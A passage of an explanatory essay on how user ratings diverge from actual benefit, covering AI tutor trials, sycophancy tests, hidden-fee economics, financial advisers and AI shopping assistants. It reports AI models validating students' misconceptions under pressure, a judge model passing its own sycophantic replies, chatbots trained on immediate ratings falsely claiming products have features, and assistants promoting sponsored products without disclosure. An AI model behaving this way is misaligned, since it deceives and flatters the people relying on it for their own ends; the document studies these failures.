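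The smoothness of the lecture seems to explain much of this. The researchers interviewed 17 students, and 15 found the active classes disjointed by comparison. Students mostly took "effective" teaching to mean clear, organized and smooth, and those who rated the instructor as effective also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers accounted for that rating, the teaching method made no detectable difference to how much students felt they had learned. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning more accurately, so the error may be largest among beginners.

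Not all students make this mistake, and those who do may still value active teaching. Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that students liked the active classes and felt they learned from them, but felt more positive about a highly polished lecture. In an observational study, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little group work. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomized trial in which medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students all had at least one degree, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.

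A teacher can also try to correct the error directly. In a later course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining that active learning works and that the feeling of learning can be misleading. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend an early test to show students what they have actually learned. An AI tutor could easily give both the explanation and the test, and if students came to judge their learning more accurately, their ratings would better measure how well the tutor teaches.

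### GPT-4 in Turkish mathematics classes

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly 1,000 high-school students. The experiment, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic and students practised on set problems, then took an exam on similar problems without computers, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

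During practice, one group used textbooks and notes. A second used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, where the model was instructed only to act as a mathematics tutor. The third used a guarded version, which had the correct solutions and teacher-written instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table compares each AI group with the textbook group.

| Tutor | Practice grades | Exam grades without help | What students believed |
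|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as their peers |
| Guarded GPT-4 | 127% higher | about the same | They had done significantly better |

Most students with plain GPT-4 asked it for the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students used it as a "crutch" and so did worse when they lost access to it. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

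From either practice grades or students' beliefs, the school could have correctly ranked the guarded tutor above the plain one. But it could not have learned from either measure that plain GPT-4 was worse than a textbook, or that the guarded version was no better than one. A company that compares only its own products could keep improving its ratings without finding out whether students would learn more using none of them.

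The two tutors differed in more than their willingness to give answers. Plain GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time, according to Dolan, while the guarded version had the solutions. Comparing the groups therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from skipping the work and how much from copying mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should help, but students would have even less reason to work through an answer themselves.

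### When a student pushes for agreement

An AI tutor can also fail by giving in to a student who is wrong, and preference training can encourage this in any chatbot. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) built a test for this called EduFrameTrap. Language models wrote and checked its 360 misconceptions, which come from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

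In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception and the tutor replies. The student then pushes for agreement in one of three ways: by citing their notes or teacher, by asking the tutor not to say they are wrong, or by using advanced terms that don't belong in the lesson. For example, a student who thinks a moving object needs a constant push might bring up relativity. The test scores only the tutor's reply to this pressure.

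Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 misconceptions to develop the test and the other 252 to test GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced by newer models. The tutors validated the misconception in 14.1% of replies.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses misplaced advanced terms | 7.7% | 17.9% |

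The overall rates were almost identical, at 14.2% and 14.0%, but the models' weaknesses differed. GPT-5.2 gave in most often when a student wanted reassurance. Claude gave in most often when a student used advanced terms, and more so if the student had first stated the misconception hesitantly (27.0%) rather than assertively (14.3%).

The same two models also judged the replies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, so a company that used it to check a GPT-5.2 tutor would have recorded a perfect score. Claude flagged 14.1% of those same replies. GPT-5.2 was also lenient towards Claude, flagging 5.3% of its replies, while Claude flagged 13.9% of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and decided that the tutor had given in on 520 of them.

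Kasneci and Kasneci also found 10 failures in a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were failures, the overall failure rate would be about 23% rather than 14%. The sample is small, though, and the people checking it had written the test.

### Can softening a correction be good teaching?

Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that a tutor may be right to soften a correction. Harsh feedback can discourage students, and a student who gives up learns nothing. A good tutor may also have reason to follow a teacher's conventions. Kasneci and Kasneci accept all of this and don't count a reply as a failure merely for being warm, cautious or deferential. They count it as a failure only if, after the student has pressed for agreement, the tutor endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that it should have corrected.

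This is a good answer for replies that plainly tell the student they are right. It is less convincing for blurred ones, because reasonable people can disagree about how much blurring is too much, and the two judges disagreed on 11.7% of replies. Kasneci and Kasneci also acknowledge that they haven't shown that giving in causes lasting misconceptions. A student who gets a softened correction might still accept a full one later. To find out, researchers would need to test students some time after giving them firm or softened corrections.

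The student in the test is also always wrong, so a tutor that rejected everything students said would get a perfect score. The test needs some conversations in which the student's notes are right.

### What a helpfulness rating measures

In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 student code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a program failed a test, an AI tutor gave the student feedback, which the student could rate. The researchers used a language model to judge how well each message taught, for example whether it located the mistake and avoided giving away the answer. The model also judged how much of the feedback the student used in their next attempt and whether they applied it correctly.

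Students' use of the feedback predicted their ratings better than teaching quality did. A tutor trained on these ratings would therefore learn to write feedback that students can act on immediately, which could be a well-chosen hint or a line of code to copy. The wording of the rating scale may partly explain the link. The top score meant "helpful, all fixed" and the next one "helpful, not all fixed", so students were partly reporting whether their program now worked. Niousha and colleagues don't treat the ratings as a measure of learning.

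The study also gives some evidence that students will use feedback from a tutor that withholds answers. The course used one GPT-4-based tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. The newer one looked for likely misconceptions before addressing them, and it avoided revealing the answer in 99.65% of messages, up from 93.95%. Students used a larger share of its feedback than of the older tutor's on every assignment. However, different students took the course each year, and the rate at which they applied the tutor's advice correctly did not rise on every assignment.

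### Scoring tutors by learning gain

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, scored AI tutors on what students could do afterwards. The study covered 2,383 people preparing for questions from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. They took a 27-question test, spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, and then had an hour with an AI tutor or an expert human tutor, or watched unrelated videos. Finally, they took a second test with new questions of the same type and difficulty, without help. The score was

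learning gain = percentage correct on the second test − percentage correct on the first

The researchers told the AI tutors to aim for a high score on the second test but never showed them its questions, so that a tutor could not raise the score by teaching the answers. The researchers also swapped the order of the two tests for about half of the students, so that an easier second test would not look like learning.

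People who watched the videos still improved by 7.8 percentage points, perhaps from reviewing their mistakes and practicing the test. People with human tutors improved by 14.9 points, and the average gains for 12 AI tutors ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points. About half of each tutor's apparent gain would therefore have happened without the tutor, so a company that advertised the raw gain would be exaggerating its tutor's effect.

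AI tutors as a group were statistically equivalent to human tutors, meaning any difference was probably smaller than about four points. The researchers could not establish equivalence for verbal questions alone. StudentBench also had no group that practised GRE questions for an hour without a tutor, so it doesn't show how much talking with a tutor added to the practice.

In a second part of the study, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems written by the AI tutors. The experts' preferences clearly distinguished most of the AI tutors, and they particularly liked the work of Anthropic's Opus models. One version of Opus 4.8 had the highest average learning gain among students and Opus 5 came tenth out of 12, but all the differences in learning gains could easily be due to chance. Experts' approval may be better informed than students', but it is no substitute for measuring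 what students learn.

Companies may prefer ratings because learning gains are expensive to measure. In StudentBench, each tutor taught about 160 students, and gains varied by about 16 points from one student to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two tutors, a company would need roughly 1,000 students for each. At the $50 per session that StudentBench offered participants, that comparison would cost about $100,000.

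Across the 12 tutors, the number of messages students sent was only weakly related to how much they learned, with a rank correlation of 0.20. A tutor scored on messages could therefore raise its score by chatting more, without helping students learn more. In the mathematics sessions, students who sent more messages did solve more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more problems learned more.

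Northcutt and colleagues also asked students to rate how helpful the AI tutor had been, before the second test could influence their answers. They published the data, so other researchers can check whether the students who gave the highest ratings learned the most.

### Two trials in real classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi's online mathematics platform offered a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat with LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

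| Help after a mistake | Correct on retrying the same question | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the retry, both kinds of tutor beat the written hint by more than 25 points. On the next unit, where pupils had to apply what they knew to a new topic, human tutors beat the hint by 4.5 points and LearnLM beat it by 10. Success on the retry is therefore a poor measure of how much a tutor has taught, and it would not have distinguished LearnLM from the human tutors. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

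The human tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's messages without changes. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM tried to dig deeper into why it was right. This supports the argument for softening, at least on pace, but a tutor can stop questioning a pupil without telling them that a wrong answer is right.

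For helpfulness, pupils rated interactive tutoring 3.9 out of 5 and written hints 3.6. These ratings agree with the learning results, but only 27 pupils answered the survey, so the difference could be due to chance.

A much larger trial found better learning without better ratings. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, worked with instructors who designed their own AI tools for courses such as statistics, optimization and data analysis. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or wait a term, then compared how each group's results had changed from earlier years.

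Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. Ratings in end-of-term course evaluations fell by about 0.1, too little to distinguish from no change. Attendance, homework completion and other measures of engagement did not detectably change either. A university that judged the tools by its course evaluations would have seen no reason to keep them.

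Students rated the tools much more favorably when asked about them directly. For every student who said the AI had worsened the course, about 16 said it had improved it. But only 2,019 of the 4,898 students in the classes with AI answered this survey, and there was no comparison with other teaching aids. The tools could look popular or unremarkable depending on the question, and neither question measured how much exam scores had risen.

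Most of the instructors designed tools that made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. This may be why their students did better than the students in Turkey who used plain GPT-4, although the students, subjects and models also differed. The trial was too small to show which of the many designs worked best.

### When students enjoy what works

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, provide good evidence against a general conflict between how good easy learning feels and how much it teaches, which would make every popular tutor suspect. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed AI, including an ordinary ChatGPT account, and the others banned it.

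Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. They also enjoyed the learning 13% more. Some of them broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

Students who had used AI also estimated fairly accurately how much it had raised their scores, and the kinds of students who thought they had gained most had in fact gained most. Students without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. Trying the tool seems to have improved students' judgement here, but the Turkish students used AI in four sessions and still misjudged its effect.

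The difference may depend on whether the AI does the work that students need to practise. In Turkey, students had to learn to solve problems, and GPT-4 could solve them on the students' behalf. In the American experiment, the test covered facts and concepts, and students most often asked the AI for explanations. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, so the AI mainly took over work that the test did not measure.

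The essays support this explanation. Contractor and Reyes distinguished students who used AI to understand the topic from students who had it write for them. Having AI write improved the first essay, but the improvement disappeared a week later when everyone had to write without AI. The students who had asked for explanations kept their gains on the test, and their later essays tended to be better. However, students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

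People can also want to be challenged. When Li and colleagues asked students how to improve the AI tools, 22.7% of the 1,157 who answered wanted harder and more varied practice questions, while only 8.6% wanted less AI. A tutor that makes students work won't necessarily be unpopular, particularly if they can see themselves improving.

### Training a tutor on later results

Most of these trials evaluated a finished tutor by how much people learned, but a developer could also use learning as the reward in training. Kasneci and Kasneci cite work by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to shift language models from solving problems towards teaching people how to solve them.

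In an invented example, a student asks for the answer to a problem. If the tutor gives it, the student rates the reply 4.6 and has a 40% chance of solving a similar problem alone the next day. If the tutor gives a hint instead, the rating is 4.1 and the chance is 55%. A tutor trained only on ratings learns to give the answer. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of w points whenever the student solves the later problem:

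score for the answer = 4.6 + 0.40w

score for the hint = 4.1 + 0.55w

The hint scores higher once w exceeds 0.5 / 0.15, or about 3.3. The developer can give the later test to only a random one in ten students and make the bonus ten times as large. This gives the same incentive on average, but the scores become noisier and training needs more conversations.

The later problem has to be new to the student, and the tutor must not be able to help with it. The student also has to come back the next day, and those who do may be more motivated. A tutor could raise its average by discouraging weaker students, unless the developer counted every student who didn't return as failing the problem.

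Real students may not supply enough conversations for this kind of training, so developers are likely to use simulated students, as researchers did for the planning tutor. The simulation must then correctly model how people learn. If simulated students learn as much from reading a solution as from working it out, training won't reward the tutor for making students practise. The tutor would then repeat the mistake of the Harvard students who preferred the lecture, but still score very well with simulated students. Developers would find the problem only by testing real students working without the tutor.

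## Hidden fees and biased financial advice

A company that exploits its customers' mistakes seems to invite competition, because a rival could win those customers by explaining the mistake and offering a fairer deal. If this worked reliably, the market would reward correction even where a company's own sales figures show no benefit from it. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about equipment that needs expensive supplies. He thought manufacturers had good reason to charge more for the machine and less for the supplies, and to tell buyers about the lower total.

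*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows that the argument can fail even when competition is intense and advertising is free. Its model covers *add-ons*, optional extras that some customers don't think about when they choose the main product. Ink is an add-on to a printer, and the paper cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

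### Why an honest hotel may gain nothing

In an invented example adapted from theirs, a hotel spends $100 to provide a room. It charges guests $20 for parking, which costs it nothing to provide, and mentions the fee only in the small print. Half the guests overlook the fee and pay it. The other half expect such a fee and park elsewhere, an inconvenience they would pay $5 to avoid.

The average guest brings in $10 in parking fees, so competition drives the room price down to $90. Unaware guests pay $110 in total, while aware guests bear a total cost of $95. The hotel makes $10 on each unaware guest and loses $10 on each aware one.

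Now an honest hotel opens next door with free parking. It has to charge $100 for a room to cover its costs, so it advertises its rival's parking fee. Guests who see the advertisement still choose the rival, because parking elsewhere brings their total there to $95. Guests who miss it compare only the room prices, $90 and $100, and choose the rival too.

The rival has no reason to explain the fee either, since every guest who learns about it goes from earning a hotel $10 to costing it $10. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Correcting the error helps the guest, but neither hotel earns anything from it.

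Hotels can keep hiding the fee when

share of guests who are unaware > cost of avoiding the fee / size of the fee

In the example, the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. The table shows what would happen if hotels hid the $20 fee in other circumstances. The honest hotel always charges $100.

| Guests unaware | Cost of avoiding the fee | Room price | Unaware guests pay | Aware guests bear | Aware guests prefer |
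|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 | $90 | $110 | $95 | Hidden fee |
| 30% | $5 | $94 | $114 | $99 | Hidden fee |
| 10% | $5 | $98 | $118 | $103 | Honest hotel |
| 50% | $15 | $90 | $110 | $105 | Honest hotel |

Competition works as Shapiro expected when few guests are unaware of the fee or when avoiding it is a lot of trouble. Hotels then advertise the fee and lower it until nobody bothers to avoid it. If avoiding the fee costs a guest $5, hotels charge $95 for the room and $5 for parking, and everyone pays $100.

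Educating only some guests can make things worse for the rest. If a consumer group cuts the share of guests unaware of the fee from 50% to 30%, the guests it reaches save $11, but those still unaware pay $4 more because fewer people are left to subsidize the room. Hiding the fee stops being profitable only when the unaware share falls below 25%.

Experience can also undermine a hidden fee. Suppose a bank charges $20 whenever a balance falls too low, avoiding the fee costs the customer $5, and the situation arises ten times. If unaware customers pay five times before they learn to avoid the fee, the share of customers who must be unaware for the hidden fee to last doubles from 25% to 50%. If they learn after paying twice, the required share rises to 125%, which is impossible. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they hold an account, but they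 expect new customers, forgetfulness and newly invented fees to sustain the practice.

Gabaix and Laibson assume that a customer who learns about one company's fee becomes wary of every company's. Their model also leaves out customers who would buy nothing if they knew the full cost. A company that educated those customers would lose them. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that outsiders such as consumer magazines can help, but note that nonprofit ones may lack money and commercial ones may have bad incentives. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend frequent changes to a portfolio, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

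### Which mistakes financial advisers corrected

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested whether financial advisers correct their customers' mistakes by sending trained testers to advisers with different investment portfolios. Some testers had chased returns by buying whatever had recently risen, a mistake that benefits advisers financially. Others held portfolios that earn advisers little, such as a large holding in one company's stock or a diversified set of index funds, which track the market and charge very low fees.

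Advisers generally failed to correct their clients' biases. They encouraged clients who chased returns. They also urged clients to buy actively managed funds, which charge more because managers pick the investments, even when those clients already had diversified, low-fee portfolios.

The index-fund clients make the study more informative because their portfolios needed little correction. Advisers who only wanted to avoid contradicting clients would have left those portfolios alone. The advisers in the study challenged the index-fund strategy even though it was good, and they supported other clients' bad strategy. In both cases their advice favoured higher fees.

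Some of the advisers may have sincerely recommended what they would buy themselves, since other research suggests that many advisers share their clients' mistaken beliefs. But a firm that promotes whoever brings in the most fees could end up with such advisers without looking for them.

In a statement published by the Democrats on the US House oversight committee, Schoar gives another reason honest advisers may struggle. When many clients know little about finance, less scrupulous advisers can lure them with exaggerated claims. An honest adviser may therefore never get the chance to educate clients, unlike the honest hotel, which loses guests after educating them.

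### Automated advice from a brokerage

Financial advice software doesn't earn commissions, but its owner may. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied an automated adviser that recommended portfolios to a brokerage's clients, and found that it reduced several well-known biases. According to the 2018 version of the paper, the brokerage was in India and offered the tool free. The tool used three years of share prices to calculate the mix of stocks with the best balance of risk and return, and clients could place all the necessary trades with one click.

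D'Acunto and colleagues compared each client's trading before and after they first used the tool. The disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained and hold on to those that have lost, fell by about 30%. The tendency to sell the best performers in a portfolio rather than the middling ones fell by about 26%. Return-chasing fell by only about 1%, but these clients had shown little of it beforehand.

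The financial benefits went mainly to clients who had owned very few stocks. Those with one or two roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who already held more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve. Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by about 15%.

The brokerage had a financial reason to offer a tool that corrected some mistakes, because spreading money across more stocks requires trades. But a brokerage that judged the tool by the trading fees it generated would promote it to clients with large portfolios, who gained least from it. D'Acunto and colleagues recommend aiming such tools at people who hold few stocks.

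Clients who try a new tool may have been about to change their habits anyway. To check this, the researchers compared clients who answered an adviser's call and used the tool that day with clients who missed a similar call. The reductions in bias also appeared in this comparison, but the overall fall in volatility did not. Clients who answered could still decline to use the tool, so the comparison is not fully random. It is also unclear how much clients learned, because the tool's own trades were free of these biases and could improve clients' trading without changing their judgement.

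Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, studied a large American service that combines software with human advisers. The service moved people who had managed their own money from individual stocks and actively managed funds into low-cost index funds, the opposite of what the advisers in the audit recommended. Utkus worked at Vanguard, which is known for selling index funds. A seller's interests can evidently favour good advice when the seller's main product is good.

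### Language models as financial advisers

About half of adults in the US and the UK say they use language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 Americans to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about saving and investing. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers throughout their lives.

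The advice was mostly sound by the standards of economic theory. Nearly everyone who followed it would own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and would have saved more than $10,000 by age 30. Many of the people surveyed had saved little at any age. Choukhmane and colleagues considered whether a model built to engage users would give them the advice they wanted to hear, but found little sign of this in the overall pattern of advice. They got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

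The advice did have faults, such as telling people to cut spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings. It also depended on how people asked. GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into shares when the question came from someone with little financial knowledge, and simulated people who sent such questions had about 5% less wealth at age 60. The people who most need correction may therefore get somewhat less of it.

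Answering a question about what to do is an easier test for an AI system than responding to a mistaken belief. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate ten common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100 and picked the one each person believed most strongly. One group discussed that belief with a version of GPT-4o instructed to correct it, and another group used a version instructed only to engage with it.

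The correcting chatbot shifted beliefs by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task. The other chatbot produced no detectable average change, but 27.6% of its users became more convinced of the misconception, versus 10.8% of people after the unrelated task. Some people also became more convinced after writing down their own reasons without a chatbot, though fewer than after using the other chatbot.

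The correcting chatbot had different instructions, but it also held a conversation over several turns, which the other did not. The researchers also excluded people who had sent too few relevant messages, but only from the correcting group, which kept 76% of its members. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, that group's average shift would still have been about 37 points. The results are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can correct financial misconceptions when its developer wants it to. They are weaker evidence that the missing instruction caused the other chatbot's failure. The study also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

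In another of their experiments, people rated arguments pitched below their level of financial knowledge as less convincing and less useful than arguments at the right level. The simpler arguments were also less effective, correcting beliefs by about 26 points compared with 54. A developer who used approval ratings to choose between the two chatbots would therefore have kept the more effective one. But both chatbots were instructed to correct people, so the experiment did not test whether people would give higher ratings to a chatbot that left their misconceptions alone.

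A model may also make the same mistakes as its users. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) warns that an automated adviser whose language model predicts that recent trends will continue would amplify the return-chasing that older, rule-based advisers reduced.

### Who pays the shopping assistant?

Shopping advice often comes from someone who earns more when the customer spends more. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of shopping sites that charge sellers a percentage of the price. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a site earns $12 on a $120 coffee machine and $20 on a $200 one, so it gains from showing the more expensive machine to shoppers who won't check for a cheaper one.

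*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted predatory sponsored products in all 200 trials, and that ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4o suggested a sponsored alternative, it disclosed the sponsorship only 29% of the time. However, users could avoid the sponsored recommendations by briefly asking for a neutral comparison table.

The paper concludes that teaching people to ask for a table would be an easy and powerful remedy. It also expects comparison services to emerge and limit how much sponsors can overcharge, because a comparison costs a fraction of a cent. This again relies on competition, and the hotel model suggests a problem. If a sponsored recommendation costs an unaware user $20 and the effort of asking for a table is equivalent to 10 cents, sponsors would hide the markup whenever more than 0.5% of users were unaware. Aware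 users would have little reason to pay for an honest assistant, since they could use the sponsored one free and ask it for a table. A comparison service would protect unaware users only if it worked without being asked.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines assistants that favour a sponsor through the questions they ask. Suppose a sponsor's laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery, and the shopper mostly works on trains. The assistant asks how much the shopper cares about screens, but not about battery life or where the shopper works. The shopper truthfully says that screens matter quite a lot. The part of the system that makes the recommendation then picks the sponsor's laptop, even though it has no information about the sponsorship. The paper demonstrates this influence with simulated shoppers, so it doesn't measure how much real shoppers lose.

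AI companies have made different choices about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its free plan and its cheaper Go plan, while its other paid plans had none. Google placed advertisements in its AI search summaries, and Anthropic said that Claude would carry none and that advertisers would not influence its answers. An advertisement below an answer gives the company a less direct reason to distort the answer than a commission on the recommended product would, but the company still earns more if people keep chatting.

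*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues for separating general assistants from sales agents. A general assistant should show alternatives and tell buyers when a product doesn't meet their needs, even if this looks like poor salesmanship. Merchants who want a salesperson should provide their own agent and disclose whom it works for. This would make the conflict of interest easier to see, but some customers would presumably overlook the disclosure, as they overlook fees.

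Having users pay removes the sponsor's influence but doesn't necessarily reward the company for correcting users' errors. Subscribers can cancel, so the company still has a reason to please them. A more direct evaluation would compare the full cost and quality of what people bought with the best option available to them. It should include cases where the sponsor's product is the best option, as *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* does, so that an assistant can't score well by rejecting every sponsored product.

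## Rating advice after its outcome is known

A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat has not yet used what they bought. Their rating depends partly on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. A rating given a month later would depend much more on the product itself.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this difference to design a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It works like ordinary preference training, except that raters learn what happened after each chat before they choose the better chat. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so a model simulates the consequences.

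### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues divide each case into a chat and a later period in which the user acts. The user's utility is the total benefit from that later period:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Each r is the benefit from one step, N is the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

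Let s be a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and let EU(s) be the utility the user can expect in that state, given what they will do after the chat. Then

foresight value = sum over all s of b(s) × EU(s)

expected hindsight value = sum over all s of w(s) × EU(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s when the chat ends, and w(s) is the probability the simulator assigns to it.

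The chat affects EU(s) in both formulas, because it affects what the user does. It also affects b(s), so a system can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic. If the simulator never sees the chat, the chat can't affect w(s), so the system can raise the hindsight value only by getting the user to do something that turns out better in the simulation.

### A television without 8K

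Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. The chatbot usually has the features of three products, which the customer can learn only by asking. The customer's utility is

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy a product without the feature they need
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, or simply 1 if they don't mind the price.

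If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the dearer one gives a utility of 0.77.

In one test chat, the customer needed 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, and the customer bought the cheaper one for $1,021. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did, and the customer bought nothing. The table is based on the assumption that the first customer was 95% sure of having bought an 8K television.

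| Chatbot's claim | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two televisions have 8K | Buys one for $1,021 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |
| None has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating based on the customer's expectations would reward the false claim. Once the customer has seen the picture, the honest answer scores higher.

### When is a simulated outcome good enough?

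Suppose the simulator doesn't have the television's specifications and assigns a 30% chance that it has 8K. Buying it then has an expected utility of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The chatbot's false claim doesn't change the 30%, so it still scores worse than an answer that leads the user to buy nothing. If the simulator's prompt included the chat, the claim might raise the 30% to 95%, and lying would be rewarded again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the chat out of the prompt.

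This stops the chatbot from inflating the simulator's estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate correct. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 60%, buying would have an expected utility of +0.2, and training would reward any claim that persuaded the customer to buy, including a false one. The danger is greatest when the simulator shares the user's error. A simulator that overrates new cafés as much as their owners do would reward a chatbot for encouraging those owners. Liang and colleagues expect the method to improve as simulators become more accurate, but a simulator that learns from human writing may also learn human optimism.

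*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that assistants trained with a more realistic simulated user handled real people's requests better, but it measured the quality of the answers rather than their later effects.

Real events can replace some of the simulation. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events and scores AI agents based on what happened. This suits forecasts, because a forecast doesn't change the event. It is less useful for advice, because records of a failed café can't show whether it would have survived if a chatbot had persuaded the owner to negotiate the rent.

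### Ratings and utility during training

The chatbots in the experiment were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model played the customer, visited two shops and chose the one with the better service. Each chatbot trained on 10,000 of these choices. In the main hindsight version, called partial hindsight, the customer learned before choosing whether the product it had bought met its needs, but learned nothing about the other products. To check the simulated customer, the researchers gave ten of the same scenarios to real people. The simulated customer agreed with the majority about the better shop in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

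With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B finished with an average rating of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71, so at least 71% of its customers must have bought something unsuitable. With partial hindsight, ratings rose to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18.

Immediate feedback did more damage when the model wrote new answers throughout training than when it learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Writing new answers presumably gave it more chances to produce false claims that customers liked.

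Liang and colleagues then tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

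A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. This also suggests that hindsight training need not lower a chatbot's initial ratings much, although the simulated customers had rated the hindsight version clearly lower. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance and no real purchases, so its evidence is weaker than one might expect from a study with 200 participants.

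Outside shopping, hindsight training improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common falsehoods, while training on immediate feedback reduced it. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues added restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, and reported that hindsight training also had an advantage on two more tests, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up that reuses the shopping data, found that preference training made models more indifferent to the truth. One form of this is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. A fact-checker could approve every sentence of such a reply, but hindsight scoring would penalize it if the customer ended up with the wrong product.

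### Costs the user never notices

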